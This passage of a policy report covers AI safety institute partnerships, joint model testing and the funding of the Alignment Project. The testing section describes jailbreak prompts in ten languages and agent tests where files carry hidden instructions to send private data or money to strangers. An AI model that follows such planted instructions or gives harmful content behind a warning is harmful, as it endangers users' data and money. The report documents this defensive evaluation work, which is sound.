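Australian and UK ministers later signed a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of how two governments intend to work together, in Canberra on 25 May 2026, but it doesn't settle the matter. According to the Australian Government's *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*, the two countries plan to share information, do joint research on ways to measure and manage risks, and support the Network. The agreement would also make staff exchanges possible, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

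Neither announcement gives a sum for the joint research, and the Australian one doesn't mention the Alignment Project. The two institutes could do the research with their own staff, without a shared fund.

To trace the contribution, an official should first ask the department which budget it came from, since it may not be the institute's own. Australia's AI Safety Institute lists CSIRO, the source of Australia's share of the San Francisco pledge, among the bodies it works with. The official should also ask for a contribution letter or grant agreement, because a list of backers doesn't show that any money has been paid.

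Canada's contribution is much easier to check than Australia's. The Canadian government published the amount on the first day, CIFAR published the earmark a week later, and the four winners' names and grants followed in February. Publishing these details took Canada almost no effort, and Australia could still do the same.

### The renewed UK–Canada partnership

On 13 October 2026 the UK and Canada renewed their cooperation on AI security. The new agreement builds on the 2024 partnership and on a wider one on growth and innovation from 2025. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three areas of work:

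- *Standards.* The two countries plan to develop standards that are compatible with each other, so that each can recognise good security practice in the other. They will also look for subjects on which to seek common international standards.
- *Information.* They plan to share more about AI security problems. Sensitive reports can go through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They will also compare ways of making their societies and economies more resilient.
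- *Technical work.* They plan regular exchanges on what the most advanced AI can do, what new risks it brings and how to test it. They are also "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated tests, so neither is a firm promise yet.

The announcement doesn't specify any funding for joint research or mention the Alignment Project. The governments may fund more research together under another arrangement, but the four Canadian teams can't count on this one, or on another Alignment Project round soon, for their next grant. The UK institute thought a similar programme was unlikely in 2026.

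The two countries may still be just as interested in working together. The agreement gives their institutes access to things that a research grant can't buy, such as sensitive reports about new risks. A small partner seems able to keep a close relationship with the UK without paying every year. Australia has a similar agreement, but the size of its contribution to the fund is unknown, as is whether any of it was in cash.

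### Before signing

Canada's arrangement is a good model for a small funder, with a few gaps to fill first. Before it announces a sum, the funder should settle these points with the lead institute:

- *Cost the whole grant, including renewals.* With C$1 million and grants of C$165,000 a year, a funder can afford six years of grants in total. It could support three teams for two years, or four teams for one year with two renewals. Applicants should know which before they plan their staffing.
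- *Treat the earmark as a minimum.* The agreement should say that other funders may still support the country's researchers, and may top up a grant that the small funder can't pay in full. Otherwise, a contribution meant to help local teams could limit what they receive.
- *Ask how many local researchers are likely to apply.* If the answer is ten, the earmark may be the only way to be reasonably sure of an award. If it is 100, the researchers will probably do well without one, and the funder may get more from using its money to fill gaps in the programme.
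- *Decide what happens if too few local proposals are good enough.* The money could return to the funder, wait for the next round or go to the best project from another country. A promise of "up to" a certain sum lets the funder keep what it doesn't spend, but the published total for the whole programme may then be too high.
- *Keep the money at home if the law or the auditors make foreign payments difficult.* CIFAR can support Canadian teams in Canadian dollars under its own programme. A funder that promises a fixed sum in pounds takes on a currency risk. If the Canadian dollar lost 10% of its value against the pound, a promise of £548,000 would cost C$1.11 million instead of C$1 million.
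- *Get the help in kind in writing.* "Computing and expert support" could mean C$150,000 of credits and a call every month, or much less. The agreement should give a minimum for each team and name the organisation that provides it.
- *Compare the offer with a domestic grant round.* CIFAR could have paid for ten Catalyst projects with the same C$1 million. A funder whose own programme already has good reviewers and enough applicants in the field should join only if it can name something that the partnership adds.
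- *Publish the terms.* A short notice with the amount, the earmark and the date of the first payment would be enough. Once the awards are made, the funder can add the names of the teams and what each one receives.

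## Sharing staff and tests instead of money

An institute that can't easily send money abroad can contribute work instead. The partners agree on a study and divide it up, and each pays only for its own staff and computing, so nobody has to sign a grant agreement or defend a payment to another country.

Institutes can lend each other staff, as the UK and Canada are considering, but much more has been published about joint tests. Members of the Network have run three, the first just before its launch in San Francisco. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) looked at what each member did in these tests and found no published joint test after July 2025.

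| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Differences in method | Safeguards in ten languages | AI agents |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two for leaks and fraud, two for hacking, all unnamed |
| Material | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks in each of nine languages, plus 119 hacking tasks |
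| Who ran the models | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore; Japan and Australia each repeated one language | Leaks and fraud: Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea. Hacking: UK, EU and Australia |

### Why the same test gave different scores

The first exercise was a pilot to find out whether the US, UK and Singapore institutes would get the same result from the same test. They therefore chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download, and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that they knew were too easy for the best models. Their technical staff met every week in October and November 2024.

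On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the US institute scored the model at 96.4%, the UK at 94.8% and Singapore at 89.9%. The three teams then shared their code and read the model's answers together. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams' scores differed because their software picked out the final answer in different ways and they set different limits on how much text the model could write. After the teams fixed the code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

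The largest gap was 6.5 percentage points. If the institutes had tested different models and published separately, a reader could easily have mistaken the gap for a difference in the models' ability.

The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, includes questions that the given text doesn't answer, to test whether a model makes something up. The scores were 82.7 for the US, 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the UK. No team had made a mistake this time. The US team had written detailed instructions and asked the model to reason step by step. The other two had given it basic instructions, and Singapore had added four worked examples. Because the prompts differed in several ways, it isn't possible to tell from the scores how much each difference mattered.

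Only the US institute ran the third benchmark, which covers 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages. After discussing the results, the members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer.

### Safeguards in ten languages

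The second exercise put native speakers to work. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe how the institutes tested whether two models' safeguards held up outside English. Most of the prompts asked for help with something harmful, such as a crime, a breach of privacy or a copyright violation, and some used jailbreaks. The work had four steps:

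1. The institutes translated the prompts from English into nine languages, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the results.
2. Singapore gave the prompts to both models and had a third model grade the answers.
3. Staff at the institutes graded the same answers by hand, using a guide that Singapore had written. Each institute took between one and three languages.
4. Where the person and the automated grader disagreed, the person's judgement counted, and the person noted the reason.

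The human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, especially against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreaks safely. But on privacy, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

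The automated grader disagreed with people on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages.

| Language | Answers on which the automated grader and people disagreed |
|---|---|
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

Most often, the model had opened with a warning and then given harmful information. The automated grader tended to accept such answers because of the warning. In Japanese, the disagreement rate was larger than the average gap of 11.4 points between the two models. A test without human graders could therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about which model was safer if most of the errors had been in one model's answers.

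The scores are rough because the institutes ran the tests only once per language, and most languages had few graders to check each other's work. Vij and colleagues present the results as indicative and put more weight on what the institutes learned about method.

### Agents that use tools

The third exercise tested AI agents instead of conversation. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two studies, one led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and one led by the UK on hacking.

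#### Fraud and leaks

In Singapore's study, two agents had simulated tools, such as one for reading files. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent came across contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. A third group of tasks was harmless but easy to do unsafely. For example, the user might ask the agent to post messages from a file, one of which contained a password.

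The agents passed far fewer tests than the chat models had. One passed about 46% on average across the languages, and the other about 23%. Not every failure meant that an agent had caused harm, because refusing the request or failing to work the tools also counted as a fail on some of the harmless tasks. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The models and tasks also differed from those in the second exercise, so the lower pass rate is only a hint that agents are harder to make safe.

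Small differences in pass rate between languages could easily be due to chance. Each agent attempted each task only once per language, and if the 156 tasks are treated as a random sample, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way.

Two models graded the agents this time. One model's grades differed from human graders' on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23% to 41%. The models were usually too lenient and were least accurate in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In the second exercise, Kiswahili hadn't been among the six languages with more than 5% disagreement. An institute therefore can't assume that an automated grader that works in its language on one kind of test will work on another.

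France and South Korea added studies of their own. The French institute noticed that the automated grader was instructed to work out whether the task was malicious, which the testers already knew, so it rewrote the instructions. The Korean institute varied the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, and found no significant effect on safety. It also found that larger models generally passed more often than smaller ones, with one exception that it couldn't explain.

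#### Hacking

The UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 119 hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each. They first used the same settings to check that their systems matched, then each changed different settings. The Kenyan, Canadian and Korean institutes helped analyse the results.

Several of the findings could save an institute money. Running ten attempts at each exercise instead of five reduced uncertainty only slightly. The institutes let the models use up to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, but the models gained almost nothing from going beyond one million. One model reached the 2.5 million limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder exercises. A limit of one million would have cut the tokens used in those attempts by 60%, probably with little effect on the scores.

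A single attempt is too few. On the easier of the two benchmarks, one model solved 45 of the 79 exercises on some attempts but failed them on others, and the other model did the same on 39. This is a reason to be cautious about Singapore's half of the testing, which used single attempts.

### What a small institute can add

A small institute's most useful contribution is staff who speak the local language and know how to test AI. A larger partner could hire translators, but they may not notice that an answer reveals half of a dangerous method, or know how local law treats it.

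Canada's work on Cantonese shows the value of this knowledge. The machine translations often drifted into Mandarin and needed heavy correction. The prompts were in Hong Kong Cantonese, but the Canadian team judged the answers from the position of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some test questions made no sense in that setting. One was a request to copy T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which was legal because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

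An institute can offer languages other than its country's official ones. Canada graded both Cantonese and Farsi. The 2025 exercises covered Telugu, and the later one covered Hindi, though India isn't a member of the Network.

Local knowledge can also change what the partners test. For the exercise on agents, the Kenyan institute wrote ten tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and built the simulated tools for them. Apart from the leaders, only one other member contributed new tasks, according to Adan and colleagues. The ten tasks were a small share of the 156, but they let Kenyan staff choose some of the dangers tested.

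### What it gets in return

The main benefit of taking part is learning testing methods. Each participant in the 2025 exercises received a grading guide and a score calculator, and could discuss difficult cases with other institutes. An institute that had never graded a model's answers could learn a lot from one round. Participating staff were also credited as co-authors, which may help their institutes recruit researchers.

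The joint exercises gave participants little new access to models. Anyone could download the models used in the first two exercises and in the hacking study. One of the two agents in the fraud and leaks study was a closed model, but Singapore ran it and sent the output to the other participants. Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to keep the access that the exercises provided. An institute that wants to test commercial models before their release will need its own agreement with the companies.

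A joint test also doesn't pay any outside researchers. Canada's Alignment Project grants support university teams, while existing staff did its work on Cantonese and Farsi. A government that wants to build up research at its universities will still need to award grants.

### What the work costs

No total for the staff time or computing in the three exercises appears to be public, but an official can roughly estimate the staff time. Running a full set of 699 prompts on two models produces 1,398 answers in each language. At three minutes per answer, which is only an assumption, one person would need about 70 hours, or two working weeks. Three languages would take six weeks of staff time, or twelve if a second person checked everything, plus time for translation.

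Some institutes reduced the work. Canada, for example, translated only 148 of the prompts into Cantonese. (Even if the other eight languages had all used the full set, the total would be 5,740, so the figure of "over 6,000" new translations that Vij and colleagues report may be slightly too high.) Using fewer prompts saves time but makes the languages harder to compare. The Cantonese prompts included none of the jailbreaks that caused the most trouble in other languages.

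Testing agents made translation much harder. The institutes translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 simulated tools written in code. If a translator changed a name in the task but left the old one in the tool, the agent could fail for a reason unrelated to safety. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that such errors made the safety results less reliable.

#### Repeating each other's work

The first exercise was meant to duplicate work, although NIST presented the Network as a way to "minimize duplication of resources". Singapore's team might never have found the problem in its code if the US and UK teams hadn't run the same test. Repeating everything would be wasteful, so the 2025 approach looks sensible. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, Japan checked the Japanese tests, and Australia checked the Mandarin ones.

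#### Relying on a few leaders

Adan and colleagues found that in every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Singapore had a leading role in all three exercises. If it left, the others would have to replace its test runs, its grading guides and much of the analysis at once.

Sources that name the leader of a joint exercise don't reliably show who did this work. Vij and colleagues say Singapore led the second exercise, while *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it. An official can learn more by asking which institute ran the models and wrote the grading rules.

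Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises, which they consider a deeper problem. Kenya's role grew from grading answers in February 2025 to designing tasks in July, but others still ran those tasks and decided how to score them. Kenya therefore helped produce a test that it might not be able to repeat. Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the work.

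The evidence comes from published documents, so it could miss work that nobody wrote down. It also can't show whether Canada and Kenya were refused a larger role or preferred a smaller one. Canada is rich, which suggests that money alone doesn't explain the division.

Having one institute run every test would also help avoid discrepancies like those in 2024, when three teams ran the same test and got three different scores. But a small institute learns less if it never runs a test itself. The leader could produce the official results, and each member could then rerun the test in its own language and explain any differences. With an open model, the reruns would require some computing and a few days of an engineer's time, but no permission from a company.

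### Telling a useful exercise from a symbolic one

Institutes that work together can easily produce a group photograph and a joint report, but it is harder to show that their work produced data others can check, changed a method, or was reused by another institute.

#### Published data

The Network shares its data fairly well. The prompts from the second exercise are public in Moonshot, Singapore's free testing software. The first report gave each institute's score, including the one that turned out to be wrong, which is more useful than giving only the corrected figures.

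The 2025 results are less open. The second report names the two models but doesn't show which scores belong to which, and the third doesn't name its models. Leaving this out may have made cooperation easier, but a government can't use the results to decide which model to buy.

Institutes may have good reasons to withhold some material. According to AISI, the Canadian institute has argued for being as open as possible about aims and methods while withholding sensitive details, such as data on chemical weapons or hacking. A useful report would at least explain what is missing and why.

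#### Changed methods

The third exercise applied lessons from the second. Singapore used two automated graders instead of one, kept their verdicts off the main sheet so they wouldn't influence the human graders, and asked the human graders to record more about each answer. The institutes had requested the change to the sheet after the second exercise.

The partners didn't follow all of their own advice. The report on the second exercise had recommended several runs in every language, but Singapore's study of agents again relied on a single run. Canada had urged the partners to take account of local culture and law when choosing questions, but the next exercise did so only in some cases.

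The exercises' influence on the Network's formal guidance is harder to trace. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed points on which members agreed, including that other testers should be able to repeat a test and that tests should consider different languages and cultures. Both points are consistent with what the exercises had found. But the US institute, which had hosted the meeting behind the list, described the emerging consensus as reflecting many of its own continuing efforts, including its draft guidance on automated tests (CAISI, 2026).

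The Network's first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), tells testers to score every model by the same criteria and to check automated graders against human judgement on a representative sample. An institute whose automated grader disagreed with people on almost one in five Japanese answers would have good reason to want that check. However, the document builds mainly on existing guidance, especially NIST's, and leaves out tests of safeguards and agents, the main subjects of the 2025 exercises. Members plan to give agents particular attention in their next guidance.

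The document also leaves open whether a cheaper version of a test can count as good practice. The hacking study offers some evidence that it can, since five attempts and a lower token limit would have given much the same results for those two models. A small institute deciding how much testing it can afford could ask the Network to repeat that comparison on newer models.

#### Reuse

The best example of reuse is the US institute's version of Cybench, the harder of the two hacking benchmarks. The UK, the EU and Australia used it in the exercise on agents, although the United States didn't take part. This saved them the work of building one, and the US institute spent nothing extra.

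It is unclear whether any member has since used Kenya's fraud tasks or the translated prompts in its own tests. The institutes could find out by asking each other once a year. If the Kenyan institute can now run a Kiswahili test on a new model without help from Singapore, the exercises have given it an ability that a one-off grant might not have paid for.

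## Keeping a joint fund independent and running

A joint grant fund is harder to keep independent and running than a joint test, which institutes can run with only their own staff and computers. A fund may take money from companies with a stake in the results, and it stops when its host no longer has the budget, staff or will to open another call for proposals. Both concerns apply to the Alignment Project.

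### Companies among the funders

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about 21% of the Alignment Project's £27 million. Microsoft, Anthropic and AWS also contribute, but the UK government gave no figure for Microsoft or Anthropic when it announced the awards, so outsiders can't work out the companies' full share. If the £27 million includes all £5 million of the AWS computing credits, OpenAI and AWS alone account for about 39%.

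The objection to company funding is that AI developers are helping to pay for research on the safety of their own systems. A finding that a common way of training models is unsafe could cost them a great deal. A company could use its money to steer researchers towards problems it already knows how to solve, or away from results that would embarrass it. Even if it does neither, it gains a reputation for responsibility before the research has produced any results.

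The UK's AI Security Institute is also in an awkward position. It tests the most advanced models, and it advertises its "priority access to top models" when recruiting staff. An institute that relies on the same companies for both access and money has two reasons to avoid a quarrel with them.

In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist until 2026, says he thinks safety work inside AI companies covers a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that outside groups might find the strategies that work. If company money drew outside researchers towards the same narrow range, the fund would lose much of its purpose. Resolution, a non-profit that Irving co-founded in 2026, also argues for staying outside the companies, because its researchers may find that alignment is harder than hoped and could say so more loudly from there.

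Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reports one public criticism of OpenAI's grant. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the research but warned against depending on foreign technology companies that could gain undue influence over how the UK governs its data. His concern was mainly about who owns the data centres, and Civo competes with AWS and Microsoft.

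There is also a good case for taking the money. At the programme's mean grant of £450,000, OpenAI's contribution pays for about 12 projects. Developers create the risks that alignment research tries to reduce, so it seems fair for them to bear some of the cost.

### Does OpenAI have a say?

OpenAI answers the objection in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, stating that its money does not create a selection process or influence the existing one, and only increases the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" the programme can support. The dates fit this account, since OpenAI announced its grant three months after the last planned decision date.

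Renaissance Philanthropy, also one of the project's backers, is helping to administer OpenAI's grant. An intermediary can keep a company at a distance from the researchers it funds, but OpenAI doesn't explain what this intermediary does. Renaissance Philanthropy might sign the grant agreements and supervise the projects, or it might only pass on the money.

The programme's rules allow funders more influence than OpenAI claims to have used. Under the AI Security Institute's guidance, each funder may review and score full applications by its own criteria. The institute's answers to applicants limit this to "certain funders", without naming them. Neither document excludes companies. OpenAI may therefore have chosen not to use a power it had, and another company could use that power in a later round. OpenAI's claim also covers only its own money. Anthropic and AWS were backers from the day the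 call opened, before anyone had assessed an application.

OpenAI's statement also leaves open how the programme matched the money to projects. If reviewers approved more projects than the original funds could cover, somebody had to decide which ones the extra £5.6 million would support. The institute may have gone further down a ranked list, which would have given OpenAI no influence, or OpenAI may have picked its favourites from the approved projects, which would have shaped the final selection without changing the process.

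| Possible route of influence | What OpenAI has stated | What would settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring or choosing projects | It has no influence on the selection process | The panel's ranking, and a list showing who paid for each project |
| Setting the research topics | It did not create a new programme, and the topics were public almost seven months before it joined | A record of who approves the topics for each round |
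| Conditions on grants, such as a right to delay publication | Nothing specific | The grant agreements for the projects it supports |
| The hope of more money later | Nothing specific | A commitment covering several rounds |

The prospect of future funding is the hardest of these to deal with. An official who hopes OpenAI will pay again may turn down a project likely to annoy the company, even if nobody at OpenAI has asked for that, and no scoring rule can prevent it.

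Companies can also be connected to a fund through its advisers. The AI Security Institute relies on expert advisers to guide the project's research focus, and one of them, Sydney Levine, is a visiting research scientist at Google DeepMind. Google doesn't back the project, so a limit on company money would not affect this link. Advisers should declare their interests separately.

A fund that wants company money can agree on a few rules before it opens a call for proposals. Companies would have no right to score proposals or delay publication, and the fund would publish the source of money for every project. It could also cap the share that any one company pays. A 20% cap would have cost the Alignment Project only about £250,000 of OpenAI's money, while a 10% cap would have cost it about £3.2 million, enough for seven average projects. The lower cap is worth that loss only if the other rules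 are weak.

### The second round that did not open

On 20 February 2026 ministers announced that a second round would open that summer, and the AI Security Institute told researchers the same. By 13 August, according to the project's website, applications were closed and the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". The institute gave no reason for the change, but it expected to offer other academic grants.

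No later call has been found. At the end of May, the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page described only two older programmes: the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, and a closed scheme that had chosen 20 projects on AI's risks to society. The institute's home page featured no new call in mid-October, though one could be open without appearing there. If the promised academic grants resemble the Challenge Fund, each project could receive up to £200,000, a fifth of the Alignment Project's usual maximum.

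The change matters most to the 41 teams that wrote a full application in the first round and won nothing. The institute had told them they could revise their proposals and try again, but there is now no second round to enter.

Much had changed between February and August, starting with the staff. Irving decided to leave the institute for family reasons and move back to California, while staying on as an adviser. In June, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported that researchers from the institute's alignment team and a research group called Timaeus had started a non-profit called Sequent, since renamed Resolution. The founders include two more members of the alignment team, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts. That team had run the Alignment Project, and Holness-Tofts had led its strategy and operations, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. (MATS and Resolution both describe the project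 as a £30 million fund. The official figure is "over £27 million", so they may be rounding up or counting later contributions.)

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister on 20 July, according to WXXI News' *Andy Burnham becomes U.K. prime minister* (2026). He abolished DSIT, the institute's parent department. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, and responsibility for research funding went to an enlarged business department, according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) presents the wider reorganisation as a way to build a stronger and more strategic centre of government.

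David Lammy and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had announced the second round. Burnham sacked Lammy, according to Khaleej Times' *New UK PM Burnham reshapes cabinet with key appointments* (2026). ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* reported that Narayan gained a seat in the cabinet. The new government therefore raised AI's status while breaking up the department responsible for it.

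The fund may also have run out of money. OpenAI's grant was for projects "in the current round", and if the rest of the £27 million was too, the funders would have had to contribute more for a second round. The UK institute's extra £120 million came in the October Budget, too late for a summer call.

None of these sources links the missing round to the departures, the change of government or a lack of money. Irving describes the institute warmly and thinks government obstacles to its work have in many ways decreased. The institute may have dropped the round before Burnham took office, since the website could have changed at any time before 13 August. A partner should ask the institute when it made the decision and whether it consulted the other funders.

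### Why the fund depends on its host

The other funders still had money of their own, but the UK institute did most of the work. If each of the 800 expressions of interest took one specialist half an hour, the first stage took 400 hours. Finishing it within a week, as the institute planned, would have needed about 11 people working full-time. Helping the 101 shortlisted teams took more time.

A joint fund still has work to do after it makes awards. If each of the 60 projects has a monthly call with its sponsor, and each call takes two hours including preparation and notes, the calls take 120 hours a month, or about three-quarters of a full-time job. Checking financial reports takes additional time. A partner that joined to benefit from the experts who do this work can't easily replace them when they leave.

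Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, estimates that each new department costs at least £15 million upfront, about what the Alignment Project had at its launch. Raconteur also reports industry estimates that the reorganisation could take six months. A six-month delay would push a call from July to January and its awards to the following August.

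The host's budget is uncertain even with a plan to 2029/30, because Parliament approves government spending one year at a time. Partners' financial years also end on different dates, 31 March in Britain and Canada and 30 June in Australia. If the host moves its awards from May to July, an Australian contribution may fall into a different financial year, and the department may need new approval to spend it.

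Keeping each funder's money separate gives some protection. CIFAR can continue to pay its four Canadian teams whatever the UK government does. Teams with a DSIT grant depend on whichever department took over their agreement. DSIT's grants are paid in arrears, so teams would immediately have to cover more of their spending themselves if the handover delayed payments. A project that spends £25,000 a month would have to find an extra £75,000 if payments stopped for three months. There is no sign that this has happened, but a team should know who is now responsible for paying it.

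### Four remedies and their costs

#### Multi-year agreements

Each funder could promise a yearly amount for three years and give a year's notice before leaving. The host could then keep its staff between funding rounds, and researchers could plan their next application. A company committed for three years would also have less power to make its next payment conditional on which projects the fund chose.

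The main drawback is that each institute has less flexibility in its own budget. Suppose the UK institute promised £5 million of its £60 million a year and then lost £6 million of its budget. Its other spending would have to fall from £55 million to £49 million, a cut of 11% instead of the 10% it would face without the promise. That is bearable, but a smaller institute that had promised half its budget and also lost 10% would have to cut its other spending by 20%. Most governments would also insist on a clause allowing them to withdraw if their legislature refused the money, so the agreement would make leaving slower and more embarrassing, but not impossible.

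#### An independent administrator

A separate organisation could hold the money, sign the grants and run the calls for proposals, as the Human Frontier Science Program's office in Strasbourg does. A change of government in one country would then remove at most one contribution. The organisation could also separate companies from the panel that selects projects.

The fund's administrator would charge a fee, and at an assumed rate of 7% this would take £1.9 million from a £27 million fund, or about four average grants. The administrator would probably know less about alignment than the UK institute, so the institutes would still have to lend it reviewers.

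An administrator outside government can fail too. For example, the Meridian Institute, which administered the AI Safety Fund, closed. Partners should therefore ask who would take over if the administrator closed. They should also ask who pays its running costs, because an administrator that depends on AI companies for its income would do little to reduce those companies' influence.

#### Money paid in advance

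Funders could pay the full cost of a round into an account before the call opens. Grants would then continue despite later budget cuts, and a company that disliked the results couldn't withhold the next instalment. The USAID share of the San Francisco pledge would have been much safer in such an account when the agency closed.

Finance ministries usually dislike paying before the money is needed. If a fund receives £10 million and spends it evenly over two years, it holds an average of £5 million. Unless the account earns interest, holding that money costs the governments about £400,000 over the two years at a rate of 4%, nearly the price of an average project. Governments also lose some control by paying early, because money is harder to recover than to withhold. The agreement should require the fund to return anything it hasn't spent by a certain date.

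Even if governments pay into the fund in advance, the fund could still pay research teams as they report progress. It could use its balance to help small charities that can't wait for their money.

#### A rotating host

The institutes could take turns running the fund, so that no government controlled it for long. But each handover would require a new application portal, grant agreements under a different country's law and a new group of reviewers. If a round takes as long as the first one did, a host with a one-year term would barely finish choosing projects before it had to hand them over, so terms of three years or more make more sense.

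Few institutes have enough specialists to host. Handovers can also leave nobody in charge, as when the Network had no settled chair for several months in 2025.

A cheaper option would be a deputy host that keeps copies of the applications, scores and agreements, and takes over if the main host can't continue. The AI Security Institute's application form already asks applicants to let the institute "and partners" process their data, which should make sharing easier. In 2026 a deputy could have reconsidered the 41 unsuccessful full applications without opening a new call. With £5 million, it could have supported 11 projects of average size, if 11 were good enough and their teams were still available.

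| Remedy | Effect on company influence | Effect on continuity | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year agreement | Some protection, if companies also sign | Good, unless a legislature refuses the money | Less freedom to change budgets |
| Independent administrator | Good, if companies don't pay for its running costs | Good against a change of host government | A fee, and less specialist knowledge |
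| Money paid in advance | Good protection for grants already made | Good until the account is empty | Interest, and less control over the money |
| Rotating host | Little | Mixed, because each handover could cause a gap | Repeated setting-up costs |

A fund like the Alignment Project should probably start with a three-year agreement and a deputy host, because these need little extra money. Companies should pay their contributions in full before the call for proposals opens, through an administrator that doesn't depend on them. Rotating the host is probably too expensive until more institutes can run a large call.

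### Signs that a fund is about to lapse

Partners don't have to wait for the host to announce that a round won't happen. They can look for these signs earlier:

- *A season but no date.* In February the UK institute promised a call "this summer". A firm promise would have included an opening date and a budget.
- *No new money.* The funders have awarded everything they announced, and none of them has set aside money for the next round.
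- *Departures without successors.* When Irving announced that he was leaving, he was still inviting experienced researchers to apply for his job. Partners should ask who will replace the operations staff as well as the chief scientist.
- *A new parent department.* The Alignment Project's email address and application portal both belonged to DSIT. Somebody has to move them, and the partners should know who and by when.
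- *Vaguer wording.* "The next round" became "further academic grant programs", a phrase that does not commit the institute to alignment research or to working with other funders.
- *No preparations.* The institute published its rules on the day the first call opened and held a webinar for applicants 12 days later. For a call in July, partners should see draft rules by May. If they haven't, they should ask whether the call is still going ahead while they have time to use their money elsewhere.

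## Judging whether pooling makes up for small national budgets

Governments often justify a joint fund by saying that none of them can pay for enough AI safety research alone. The argument rests on five premises:

1. One country's budget is too small to be useful by itself.
2. The pooled money is additional, meaning the funders would not have spent it on the same purpose without the joint fund.
3. The money goes to the best work.
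4. Sharing costs saves more than coordination adds.
5. The total is large enough for the research it is meant to support.

A fund can pass some of these tests and fail others. One with low running costs and excellent projects still adds nothing if its members would have paid for those projects anyway.

### Is one country's budget too small?

Canada is a useful test of how much a small national budget can fund. The Canadian institute has C$50 million over five years, according to *Securing Canada’s Global AI Advantage*, a Government of Canada briefing note for ministers. That averages C$10 million (about US$7 million) a year, which would pay for 60 grants the size of those CIFAR gave the four Canadian teams in the Alignment Project. The institute must also pay staff, but even half the money would support a respectable university programme.

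The Canadian institute's budget would not support a large specialist organisation. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the American philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving lists more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users. That is more than $35 million a year, almost five times the Canadian institute's average yearly budget.

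But a government can afford to spend more than its institute's budget. Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of Canada's November budget, lists C$150 million for the Montreal non-profit LawZero and an investment of up to C$1.6 billion in the AI company Cohere. Canada may get the Cohere money back, since it would own part of the company. The LawZero money is 15 times the Canadian institute's average annual budget, so the institute's small budget reflects the government's priorities more than its means.

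Pooling therefore makes up for small national budgets only for particular purchases, such as computing for large experiments, a test in 30 languages, or a team of 50 researchers in one place. It does not do so for university grants of C$165,000. An official proposing a joint fund should be able to name at least one purchase that pooling would make possible.

### Why governments pay less than the research is worth

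A better reason to act together is that published safety research benefits every country, including those that did not pay for it. Economists call such research a *public good*, and each government is tempted to let others pay for it.

Suppose three countries can choose from five research projects, each costing £1 million. The large country gets half the benefit of any project, the medium one 30% and the small one 20%.

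| Project | Worth to all three | Worth to the large country | Worth to the medium country | Worth to the small country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £6.0m | £3.0m | £1.80m | £1.20m |
| B | £4.0m | £2.0m | £1.20m | £0.80m |
| C | £3.0m | £1.5m | £0.90m | £0.60m |
| D | £1.8m | £0.9m | £0.54m | £0.36m |
| E | £1.2m | £0.6m | £0.36m | £0.24m |

The large country pays for A, B and C, because each is worth more than £1 million to it alone. The medium country would have paid for A and B by itself, and the small one for A, but they get those projects free, so they pay nothing. Nobody funds D or E, although each is worth more to the three countries together than it costs.

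The large country spends £3 million and comes out £3.5 million ahead. The medium country spends nothing and gains £3.9 million.

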